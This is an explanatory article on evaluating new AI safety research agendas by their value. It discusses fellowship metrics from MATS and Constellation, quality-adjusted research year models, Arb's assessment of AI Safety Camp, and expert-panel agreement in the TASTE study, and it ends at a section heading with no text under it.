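# Judging the quality of new AI safety research agendas rather than counting leads

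## What a count of new research leads leaves out

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers never intended. They work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and a growing number of nonprofits and startups. Many entered the field through fellowships, which are paid programs of a few months that pair newcomers with experienced mentors. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's publications on hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should graduate from such programs that year.

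Some programs aim to train people who start new lines of research as well as people who join existing ones. They tend to report their success as the number of alumni who have founded organizations or lead teams. That number is easy to collect but much harder to interpret, because a team can keep its staff and funding for years while working on a question that matters little or that somebody else has nearly answered.

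### Agendas, leads and the programs that produce them

A research agenda is a team's multi-year plan, which sets out the question the team is pursuing, why the answer would make AI safer, and how the team expects to find it. In AI control, for example, the question is how to get useful work out of an AI system that nobody can fully trust. An answer would let developers use such systems without first proving them trustworthy. Researchers mostly design safeguards and test them against models that try to get around them. According to Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, the nonprofit Redwood Research established this agenda, spread it through talks and conferences, and advised leading AI developers on it.

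A research lead is a person who sets and runs an agenda, usually with others working on it. Most researchers are not leads. John Teichman of MATS, a large fellowship program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that technical teams mainly wanted "Iterators", who run experiments quickly on an established agenda. Teichman nonetheless judged that the field might gain more from training people who set agendas. Most of the technical organizations interviewed expected such people to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the day-to-day experiments. Leads most need what researchers call taste, the ability to pick a promising direction, cut it down to a workable project and set priorities without constant guidance.

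Fellowships produce leads slowly, and partly as a by-product. At MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a fellow first joins a "stream", a set of projects that follows the agenda of one or more mentors. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, the fellow works there for 10 to 12 weeks and can then apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months. So nearly everyone starts by working on somebody else's agenda. The minority who become leads develop a question of their own and persuade a funder to pay for a team. Incubators take people on at roughly that stage and offer desks, advice and introductions to funders.

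The programs describe their purposes in different terms. *Apply by Jun. 7*, a recruiting notice (Dhan, 2026), says MATS aims to relieve a shortage of talent in AI alignment and security research. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to launch new AI safety initiatives because, according to its *Founding & Field-Building* page, the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page describes a five-month program to speed up AI safety research and bring talented people into it. The Constellation Incubator aimed to build "the next generation of organizations to ensure safer AI"; Constellation now recruits three to six founding teams at a time for a six-month Founders Residency. The *Navigators Incubator* page of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes Navigators as a leadership incubator for people who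 want to take ownership of a neglected problem in catastrophic risk, ideally with a project that could grow to $10 million or more.

A count of founders measures some of these aims better than others. Constellation says it does not expect every Astra fellow to start something new, so counting new organizations would miss much of Astra's purpose.

### The figures MATS publishes

When MATS recruited for its summer 2026 program, it reported 446 fellows to date, along with their papers, citations and careers. The totals have grown quickly since.

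| | January 2026 | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 446 | 500+ | 630+ |
| Papers | 150+ | 200+ | 220+ |
| Citations | 7,400+ | 12,300+ | 19,000+ |
| h-index | 37 | – | 59 |
| Alumni working in the field | about 80% | 80% of those who graduated before 2025 | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 |
| Alumni who co-founded startups | about 10% | 10% of those who graduated before 2025 | – |

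The June figures come from Dhan. The autumn totals for researchers, papers and citations come from MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, and the other two autumn figures come from MATS's application page.

The founders' share is the closest thing here to a count of research leads, but it is a share of people, so three alumni who found one startup together count three times. If the base is alumni who graduated before 2025, a smaller group than the 446, then 10% means at most about 45 people, and probably fewer organizations. The definition also varies. Dhan counts co-founders of "active" startups, while Ryan Kidd, answering for MATS in a fundraising thread, gives the same 10% for alumni who founded "AI safety orgs or teams". A new team inside an existing company would qualify only under Kidd's wording.

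Mergers also make the count harder to interpret. MATS alumni co-founded Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. In 2026, researchers from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute formed a larger nonprofit, Resolution, and Timaeus became part of it. The research continues, but the number of alumni organizations falls by one unless Resolution is counted as one.

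Every figure in the table is a count or is calculated from one, and these figures could stay much the same even if all the alumni had chosen worthless agendas. The number of fellows would not change. The share working in the field would hold up as long as employers kept hiring, and the share of founders would hold up until funders lost patience, which could take years. The number of papers would barely change either, because Kidd's version of the statistic counts preprints, which researchers can post without peer review.

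Useless work would lower citation counts more, since researchers seldom build on work they find useless. It would also do more to lower the h-index, the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each. But citations also depend on a topic's size and popularity, and a paper keeps its citations after the field drops its idea. Between January and autumn 2026, the number of MATS papers grew by a little under half, while citations grew about two and a half times. Older papers presumably account for a good part of the growth in citations.

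Other programs lead with similar numbers. Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, and Catalyze Impact, a London incubator, presented its pilot program in terms of the eleven organizations that took part. Programs do sometimes publish judgements of quality. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that mentors thought 16% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could found a new AI safety research organization, and that MATS alumni gave the scholars' research plans a median grade of 76 out of 100. But the mentors and alumni were judging promise, before any of the scholars had an agenda to run.

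### Two invented programs

A program can found more teams than another and still produce less value. In this made-up example, a team's value is how much its agenda reduces the risk of serious harm, in arbitrary units. (Models made for the Center for AI Safety use a more developed unit, the quality-adjusted research year.) Program A founds ten teams, nine worth 1 and one worth 3, for a total of 12. Program B founds three teams, worth 0, 2 and 30, for a total of 32.

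| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 3 |
| Total value | 12 | 32 |
| Average per team | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| Best team's share of the total | 25% | 94% |

Program A has founded far more teams than Program B, but B's three teams have produced more total value, even though one of them achieved nothing. A would need another twenty teams worth 1 each to match B. Counting teams would work well if they were all worth about the same, because the total value would rise in step with the number of teams. But the value of B's teams is skewed, meaning that a few agendas, in this case just one, account for most of the total. Without its best team, B would have a total value of only 2, while A would still have 9 without its best team.

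Skew also makes a program's record hard to interpret. Suppose each team that B founds has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth 1. The average team is then worth 3.9, and the average cohort of three is worth 11.7, about the same as A. But in 73% of cohorts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), no team is worth 30, so the total is 3 and B looks a quarter as good as A. Comparing two such programs requires either a great many cohorts or some way of judging the agendas themselves.

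Nobody has a direct measure of how much real agendas differ in value, but some funders spend as if the differences were large. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's biggest technical AI safety grant yet. Kidd put the cost of one additional MATS fellow at $40,800, so $160 million would pay for about 3,900 fellows.

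The grant is a forecast that could be wrong, and Resolution itself describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail". Resolution also argues for economies of scale, because its lines of research should help one another and a single organization can share the cost of security. That would be a reason to concentrate money even if agendas were fairly equal in value. The grant is therefore only suggestive evidence of skew.

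### Four questions behind one number

A new team's value depends on the answers to four separate questions, and a program doesn't answer any of them by adding the team to its count.

A count of new research leads doesn't measure how much their problems matter. Coefficient Giving says it concentrates on the most severe harms that affect the most people. One problem it wants a Navigator to own is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Whoever has them can run the system without its developer's safeguards. A team working on this problem would add no more to a count than a team that made chatbots slightly more polite.

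An agenda can fail because its approach doesn't work, even if everyone agrees that its question is important. Resolution looks for principled reasons to expect that an AI system which behaves well under test will also behave well in situations its developers cannot control. Few people in the field would call that a minor problem, but Resolution reports no known line of attack that is highly likely to succeed by itself.

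A count of research leads doesn't show whether each team can carry out its plan, even if the plan is sound. Coefficient Giving observes that most people working on catastrophic AI risk lack the information-security experience to protect AI systems from attackers such as hostile states, which is why Navigators recruits people from national security and industry.

The count also leaves out whether the work would have been done anyway. A new team's marginal value is what it adds to what the field would have achieved without it. That depends partly on whether the team would have formed without the program. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the alumni-founded organization Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. It also depends on whether somebody else would have done the research, which a founder's testimonial can't settle. In the invented example,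 if B's best team would have formed regardless, B can take credit for only 2 and A is ahead again. A new team can even set others back. Resolution acknowledges that the field is short of experienced researchers to found teams and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. A second team on the same question can still add value, but estimating how much requires careful accounting for overlap.

As a rough model, a team's value is the product of the four answers. An agenda three times as good as another on every question is then 81 times as valuable (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and one that scores zero on any question is worth nothing. This is some reason to expect value to be skewed even when agendas differ only moderately on each question. The skew is probably smaller than the model implies, because the answers are not independent. An important problem with a workable approach tends to attract other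 teams, so someone else is more likely to do the work anyway.

Programs already ask applicants about much of this. Constellation's Founders Residency looks for important work, a thesis the founders have tested on people who know the area, the right founders, and a reason to think that six months in the building would change what the organization can do. According to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* page, founders of new agendas who apply to its Residency, a longer program for experienced researchers, must explain how the work would reduce risk, what is new about it, what evidence in the first 90 days would make them revise or stop, and what they would do if MATS turned them down. The answers help decide who gets in, but the programs leave them out of the tallies of alumni and organizations they publish afterwards.

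There are three main ways to grade agendas by value. An expert panel can score a team's plans or results. MATS's *How it works* page says a panel of staff and advisors does this at the end of each block of work in the Residency. An evaluator can look for uptake, the later use of a team's results, tools or ideas by people outside the team. A funder can score its past grants once the results are in, which is known as retrospective grading. Only the panel can grade an agenda before the team has produced anything.

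## The case for counting, and for adjusting the count

Counting has practical advantages over grading. A program can count its new teams within a year of a cohort's end, at almost no cost, and outsiders can check the count by looking up whether each organization exists and employs anyone. MATS (2026), for example, reports that alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives. Evaluators should be able to agree on that total even though they might disagree about which initiatives matter.

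Judging the research itself is much harder. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, evaluated a program that puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin declined to judge the research because, they argued, it is often unclear how much a piece of work helps safety and how much it simply makes AI more capable. They used simpler measures instead, such as the number of publications, and acknowledged that these were flawed.

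Some people in the field also argue that it needs more teams, even if nobody can yet say which ones will matter.

### Hobbhahn's argument for more attempts

In September 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field was wasting talent. He thought that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment. From his impressions of hiring rounds, he estimated that there were two to twenty times as many capable people as positions, depending on the hiring bar. Existing organizations weren't growing fast enough to employ these people, so he wanted others to start new ones.

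Hobbhahn expected failures to do little harm. He argued that even if more than half of the new organizations collapsed, their staff could take their new skills to the ones that survived, and many of those people would otherwise have been unable to contribute at all. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, as long as the group had a "somewhat reasonable plan".

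One common objection was that the field lacked great agendas, and more organizations wouldn't supply them. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead research by doing it. A new group could spend a year replicating or extending other people's work before developing its own ideas. Another objection was that talent follows a power law, so a few people will do most of the valuable work and the rest hardly matter. He answered that those few are hard to predict, which is a reason to spread bets more widely.

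Suppose again that each new team has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth 1. The chance of at least one big success is then 27% with three teams, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. Each team is worth 3.9 on average, so the total expected value is proportional to the number of teams. If every program produced teams with these odds, and nobody could tell the good teams from the bad ones in advance, a funder comparing programs could do no better than to count their teams.

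The argument weakens if the odds differ between programs. If a second program's teams each had a 2% chance of being worth 30, they would average about 1.6, and it would take ten of them to match four from the first program. The odds may also fall as a program expands. If the first ten teams have a 10% chance each and the next ten have 5%, the extra teams raise the chance of at least one big success from 65% to 79%, but add half as many expected successes as the first ten for the same money. The argument also depends on the attempts being independent. Ten teams that all start by extending the same agenda, as Hobbhahn's advice allows, will tend to succeed or fail together.

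Failures probably also have bigger downsides than Hobbhahn assumed. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) focused mainly on funding technical safety research, replied in the comments that she was open to funding some new organizations, but that seed grants often led to complications, particularly with younger founders. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's PhD. Every proposal also takes up a grantmaker's time, however plentiful the money. That time was still short in 2026, when *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cited an estimate of only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide.

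Hobbhahn himself evidently thought some agendas looked better than others from the start. He named two junior researchers whose agendas he would have backed with $500,000 or more. One of them, Jesse Hoogland, went on to run Timaeus, now part of Resolution. A single pick that later attracted money is weak evidence that he can spot good agendas.

### Whether founders are scarce

Some of Hobbhahn's complaints are out of date. In 2023 he hoped that at least half of MATS's scholars would someday get jobs straight after the program. In 2026 MATS reported that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working in AI safety or security. He also thought AI safety was underfunded, but MATS now says funding is growing faster than the field's capacity to use it. The argument for more teams now rests on a shortage of people who can start and run them.

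Ryan Kidd of MATS made that argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, but estimated that the number of researchers was growing by only 25% a year, which would make it about six times larger in that time. Reaching his target would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. Kidd called founders and training programs the primary constraints. If good ideas were the constraint instead, he favored a "hits-based approach", in which funders back many long shots and expect a few to justify the rest. He admitted that he was offering "hot takes" with less evidence than he would have liked, and that he had a conflict of interest as a founder.

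A 2026 post by Constellation and Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, offers partial support. They listed founders of new organizations among the hardest roles to fill, based on two years of running programs and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. But they also thought the field was getting smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top 10%. They also had a residency to promote for people who would manage projects and organizations.

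The two claims are compatible if the scarce ability is building an organization. A count of research leads doesn't separate people who can do that from good researchers who happen to have a small team. Kairos and Constellation also believe that the field has more good ideas than people to carry them out. That is a reason to want more founders, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument for spreading bets, because anyone who can tell that there are plenty of good ideas must have some way of recognizing one.

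*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on about three years of posts and documents, found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. Its author guessed that new organizations number in the low tens each year, that fewer survive, and that "perhaps just a few" have much impact. She suspected that the field could use more founders, but thought it might equally have enough founders and too little support for them. A shortage of leaders could also be hard to detect, because researchers sometimes take over an organization out of duty when nobody suitable applies. For most topics, the review relied heavily on material from Kidd and MATS, so it isn't a fully independent check on their view.

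Founders wouldn't be interchangeable even in a severe shortage, and people who know the programs well disagree about the quality of their participants and research. One commenter on Kidd's post argued that it's very difficult to keep newcomers working on the right problem, because they switch to easier ones that turn out to be useless, and said this had happened at MATS. Another said the median MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test had risen. His critic wasn't persuaded, since a falling acceptance rate could also mean that more people were learning how to get in. The critic proposed a bet on how a set of new organizations would turn out, to be settled by a small panel of third parties after five years.

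### Quality-adjusted research years

An evaluator who doesn't want to treat everyone as equal can give each person a weight. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models that do this and presented them in 2023. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Adversarial robustness is the ability of AI systems to withstand inputs that someone has designed to fool them.)

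The weights are exchange rates. Someone who would trade an hour of a professor's work for ten hours of a research scientist's should give the professor a "scientist-equivalence" of 10.

| Factor | What earns a 1 | Other values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Research labor | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks | – |
| Scientist-equivalence | Research scientist | Professor 10; engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
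| Ability | Average machine learning researcher | 10 for an unusually productive researcher |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 10 for trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model); 0 for topics with little bearing on safety |
| Productivity | Career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Research done today | 0.8 after one year, 0.64 after two |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | Falls over a career |

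For each participant, the modelers multiply the seven factors together at every point over 60 years and add up the results:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

They do this for the career they expect with the program and for the one they expect without it. The program's benefit is the difference between the two results, and its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

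Subtracting the careers participants would have had without a program can remove nearly all of the program's credit. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, a research contest with prizes, the modelers assumed that the scientists who entered would otherwise have split their time equally between topics with a relevance of 10 and topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They expected the average after the contest to be 5.15, so the contest gets credit for 0.1, or about 2% of the relevance of the entrants' later work.

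The modelers' simplest example is an imaginary $200,000 program for ten undergraduates:

1. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so the scientist-equivalence is 0.02.
2. Each would start research in two years and continue until year 60, which makes 58 years. With every other factor set to 1, a student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs.
3. Without the program, the students would work on topics with a relevance of 0, so they would produce no QARYs.
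4. Ten students yield 11.6 QARYs. Dividing by 0.2, the cost in millions, gives 58 QARYs per million dollars.

The example leaves out the time discount. If research loses 20% of its value with every year of delay, 58 years of work starting two years from now are worth only about 2.9 years of work today, and the program's cost-effectiveness falls from 58 to 2.9.

The same steps, with more detailed inputs, apply to a real program that spent $50,000 on stipends for undergraduates doing safety research. At 1.16 QARYs per student, it would yield 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students. The total rises to 130 when the modelers add their estimates of how many students will reach each type of job, and to 900 when they adjust for ability and relevance. Adjusting for productivity, departures from the field and the time discount then lowers it to 17 QARYs, or 340 per million dollars.

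The results can be very different from a count of research leads. In the Center for AI Safety's table, a social event at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, yields 150 QARYs for $5,200, or 29,000 per million dollars. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day program for high school students, yields 43 QARYs for $9 million, or 4.7 per million. The social would add nothing to a count of new research leads, but it scores well here because it was cheap and, in the modelers' estimate, slightly changed what many established researchers worked on.

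### Where the weights come from

One reader asked how the modelers knew that a social or a workshop had changed anyone's research. The modelers replied that people with experience of the programs had guessed which topics participants would pursue before and after, and that the center had supplied the relevance of each topic. They called this "far from a perfect process" and hoped to survey participants in future, but said the ranking of the programs depended more on the cost per participant than on these guesses. The reader pointed out that this was true only if the programs changed people's research to a similar degree, and that the degree of change was itself guessed.

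Other readers asked about two hypothetical grants that the modelers had compared. Paying a scientist to study trojans for a year yields 84 QARYs, while paying a PhD student to do so for five years yields 8.7. The modelers assumed that both people had an ability of 10 and would otherwise have worked on something irrelevant. The scientist's year therefore starts at 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs, and small deductions for time and productivity bring it to 84. Their rough calculation for the student was 100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 for scientist-equivalence × 5 years × 0.5 for the time discount = 12.5, which more careful inputs reduce to a little over 8.

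Almost all of the gap comes from counting a student's labor at a tenth of a scientist's. If the two counted equally, the student's total would be about 87, slightly more than the scientist's. The modelers defended the ratio by arguing that few students become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations as the average new PhD. The case for the adjustment therefore rests partly on citations, one of the measures that a quality adjustment might be meant to improve on.

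Another commenter looked through the published code, found every ability parameter set to 1, and asked where the tenfold ability in the two grants came from. The modelers had already explained that a funder could select someone ten times better than the average scientist, but that doesn't explain why the parameters are set to 1. In the written evaluations, ability varies little between the real programs. The undergraduate and high school programs average between 0.9 and 1.1, and everyone in the programs for professionals gets exactly 1.

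The modelers wrote that most of their assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought", and that two plausible views about relevance could change a program's estimated benefit a thousandfold. Their time discount is contentious. At their rate, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. Someone who expects research to become 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because better AI systems will be available to study, would consider a year of research today worth less than three months of research done then. The choice of rate can affect whether programs for students or for professionals look better.

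### Two teams with the same score

Better inputs would make the QARY model more accurate, but it still couldn't be used to grade agendas. The model assigns relevance by topic, so everyone who works on trojans gets the same relevance score of 10. Two teams of equally able scientists would get equal QARYs even if one had a new way to detect trojans and the other was repeating a published experiment.

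The model also barely accounts for overlap. The modelers justify the time discount partly by arguing that people who enter a neglected topic early can do more to shape it, so crowding has some influence on the results. But the discount depends on the date, so a team starting today gets the same discount whether it is the first on its topic or the tenth.

There is also no scientist-equivalence for founders. Professors are perhaps the closest match, since they run research groups, but then every founder would count as 10. In the invented example from the previous section, Program A's ten founders and Program B's three would all get the same weight if they were equally able and worked on the same topic, so A would still look more than three times as good as B, although B's teams produced more value.

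The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that evaluators of research labs might prefer a measure closer to the research, such as highly cited papers. Its models suit decisions made before anyone knows what the participants will work on, such as whether to spend a budget on stipends or on a workshop.

### Arb Research's count of new researchers

AI Safety Camp's organizers commissioned Arb's assessment. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, but described Holton's investigation as independent. They focused on people who would not have become safety researchers without the camp.

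Arb looked up the careers of 101 participants in three earlier camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so since, not counting their camp projects. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in related fields, which left 8, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. A survey was less useful, because only 24 of 249 past participants answered. Four of them called the camp pivotal, which would make the rate 1.6% if the camp changed nobody else's career. Arb settled on an estimate of 5 to 10%.

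The organizers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. At Arb's rates, each additional researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. Arb calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, spent about $53,000 to support someone through a year of training. Arb tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher was slightly more valuable than funding a typical existing project, but said that assessing the researchers' quality could change this conclusion.

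Arb focused on headcount partly for a theoretical reason. It modeled a field's output as the product of the number of researchers, their effort, their productivity, and how well the field matches them to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, so Arb considered it one of the most important factors in the long run. But the limits on the other factors matter only when a field is close to them. If most AI safety researchers are working on the wrong projects, moving them to better ones could achieve as much as multiplying their number. A program could do some of this by helping its alumni choose better agendas.

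Holton later tried to convert Arb's result into QARYs. He assumed that each new researcher would do the equivalent of ten years of work at a cost of $30,000, which came to 333 QARYs per million dollars. Someone replied that an engineer counts for a tenth of a scientist in the center's models, and that with a 20% annual discount even an endless career is worth only five years. Holton then cut the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that half the researchers would become scientists and the rest would contribute nothing. This lowered his estimate to 75, and he noted that a three-year delay before they started would halve it again. With that delay, the estimate is about a ninth of the first one, though nobody had learned anything new about the researchers or their work.

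Totals from different programs also overlap. Holton described MATS as a "next step" for many AI Safety Camp participants and warned against directly comparing the two programs' costs per researcher, because they serve people at different career stages. Both programs could reasonably count the same person, or even the same organization. Apollo Research is among the follow-on projects that camp alumni reported to Arb, and MATS advertises it as one of its successes. Adding up the programs' totals would therefore exaggerate how many researchers and teams the field had gained. Arb left the quality of their research for a later study.

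## Grading agendas by expert panel

A new team's plan has no citations, users or results to measure, so people have to read it to grade it. Experts can judge whether the question matters and whether the method could answer it, and they may know of failed attempts that nobody published. They are also the most likely to notice that a plan repeats known work, which the Center for AI Safety's topic scores can't show. A panel can also report while the founders can still change direction easily.

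These advantages depend on experts roughly agreeing on an agenda's merits. If they don't, a team's grade will depend more on who happened to read its agenda than on the agenda itself.

### The Alignment Project's panel

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, used a panel to choose the first grants of its Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in depth, and 60 projects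 received funding.

About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, but three in five of those won a grant. So most rejections came in the first pass, when the institute had the most proposals to review.

The five criteria cover much of what determines a team's value. Relevance concerns the importance of the problem, feasibility concerns the approach, and team capability concerns whether the team can carry it out. Innovation partly covers overlap with other groups' work, although another group may be about to finish the same research even if nothing like it has been published. None of the criteria covers whether the research would happen without the grant.

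The winners' fields are also far apart. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead a project on the incentives and rules that surround AI systems, while Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. Very few people are qualified to judge which project is more promising. UK AISI didn't name its reviewers or give their scores when it announced the grants, so outsiders can't tell how often the reviewers agreed or how narrowly the other 41 shortlisted proposals missed being funded.

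### How often AI safety researchers agree

The most detailed evidence on agreement comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), whose main purpose was to test whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals. The test first required establishing which proposals experienced researchers preferred.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, work out questions that might have motivated those proposals, and they added some questions of their own. The model then wrote new proposals in response to the questions. Several rounds of filtering left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

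Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, then judged the proposals. Four of them rated each one. They worked alone at first, giving every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and stating how confident they were about each set of three. A 1 meant a typical AI-written idea, a 3 meant something a MATS fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher submitted revised scores.

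The study measured rater agreement, which is how often independent judges prefer the same one of two proposals. Judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
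|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly, to 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than one in five of the comparisons. Perhaps discussing a proposal helped researchers work out which of their opinions to trust.

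Baig and colleagues then built their benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, had strong confidence in both scores and had put them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

That estimate depends on some awkward choices. Many of the pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often nobody in the other discussion pair had scored both, so Baig and colleagues drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. A more conventional comparison, using only people who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The estimate also varies from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the ten-pair limit removes.

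The 77% figure applies when an expert is sure of an opinion and sees a large difference between two proposals. It is the wrong figure for a program to expect when grading its alumni. A benchmark can leave out the other cases, but a panel has to grade every team, including those on which its members have no strong view.

The recorded preferences also come from very few people. Each is a single researcher's judgement, which others then check. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, that researcher and two others supplied 79, and four of the ten supplied none. When four researchers rated a further set of proposals, which the model had based on published papers, agreement was much lower.

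### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The share attributed to each cause depends on how accurately the model classified the transcripts, but the results give some idea of which disagreements a better process could prevent.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
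| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for 32% of the disagreements. Longer reading times, better writing and a literature search would presumably prevent many of these. The two largest causes, which together account for 44%, are harder to remove. One pair of researchers considered a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) leave detectable traces in the model's behavior. One liked it as a simple first step that others could build on, while the other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different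 proposal. They understood each other but still had the same favorites after the discussion.

The 9% who didn't know about earlier work weaken the claim that experts can spot repetition, but a panel needs only one member who knows. If each reviewer independently has a 50% chance of having heard of an earlier project, all four members of a panel will be unaware of it only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). This works only if the member who knows tells the others, which is a reason for reviewers to talk and not just submit scores to be averaged.

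Baig and colleagues told the researchers to mark down an idea that a well-known public paper had already covered, but not one that they knew somebody else was working on privately. That was fair to the AI model, which couldn't have known about the private work. A panel estimating the marginal value of a new team would need to mark down both kinds of idea, because a competitor six months from publishing can remove most of the reason to start.

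### From four-month projects to agendas

A proposal in TASTE is a few hundred words long and describes a four-month project for two people. A research agenda covers several years, so its value depends heavily on what the team does after its first idea fails. The TASTE proposals also had no authors, while a real panel can look at a founder's earlier work or interview the team. UK AISI's team capability criterion requires some form of this assessment.

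Reviewers might agree more if they had more information. They would be less likely to misread a twenty-page plan whose author they could question, and a founder's record is easier to agree on than the promise of an untested idea. But a longer horizon leaves more room for different expectations about facts, which were already the largest cause of disagreement. A reviewer grading a four-month project has to guess whether a technique will work on today's models, while one grading an agenda may need a view on what AI systems will look like in three years.

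The proposals were probably also more alike than real agendas, because the same model wrote all of them and the filtering favored those that resembled the human-written originals. Nearly three-quarters of the scores were a 2 or a 3, and only 20 of 1,071 were a 5. People will agree less about which of two similar proposals is better, even if they judge large differences well.

It probably matters less that a machine wrote the proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues submitted two proposals, picked from 40 that a model had written, to a real selection meeting for the Fellows Program without telling the people who ran it. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that a model had written either. In a separate test, AI-written and human-written proposals each won about half of their direct comparisons. But the researchers who judged them also agreed with each other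 only about half the time, so the test couldn't have shown much of a difference even if one existed.

### Rating areas and rating teams

Some expert surveys cover whole areas of research. In 2025 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability. The specialists gave particularly high ratings to work on evaluating and forecasting dangerous capabilities.

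A ranking like this can help a funder decide where to invite applications, but it would be easy to misuse as a grade for teams. A weak team doesn't become valuable by choosing a highly rated area. There are also more than a hundred areas and only 53 people, most of whom will know only part of the field well, so the average for a narrow area may reflect just a few informed opinions.

A high rating for an area can make the next team's work there less valuable. If the survey persuades ten groups to work on evaluations, the area remains as important as before, but an eleventh group may have little left to add. Experts can account for this only when they rate a specific plan, because rating an area in general gives them no particular team to compare with the other ten.

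### Reviewers in other fields

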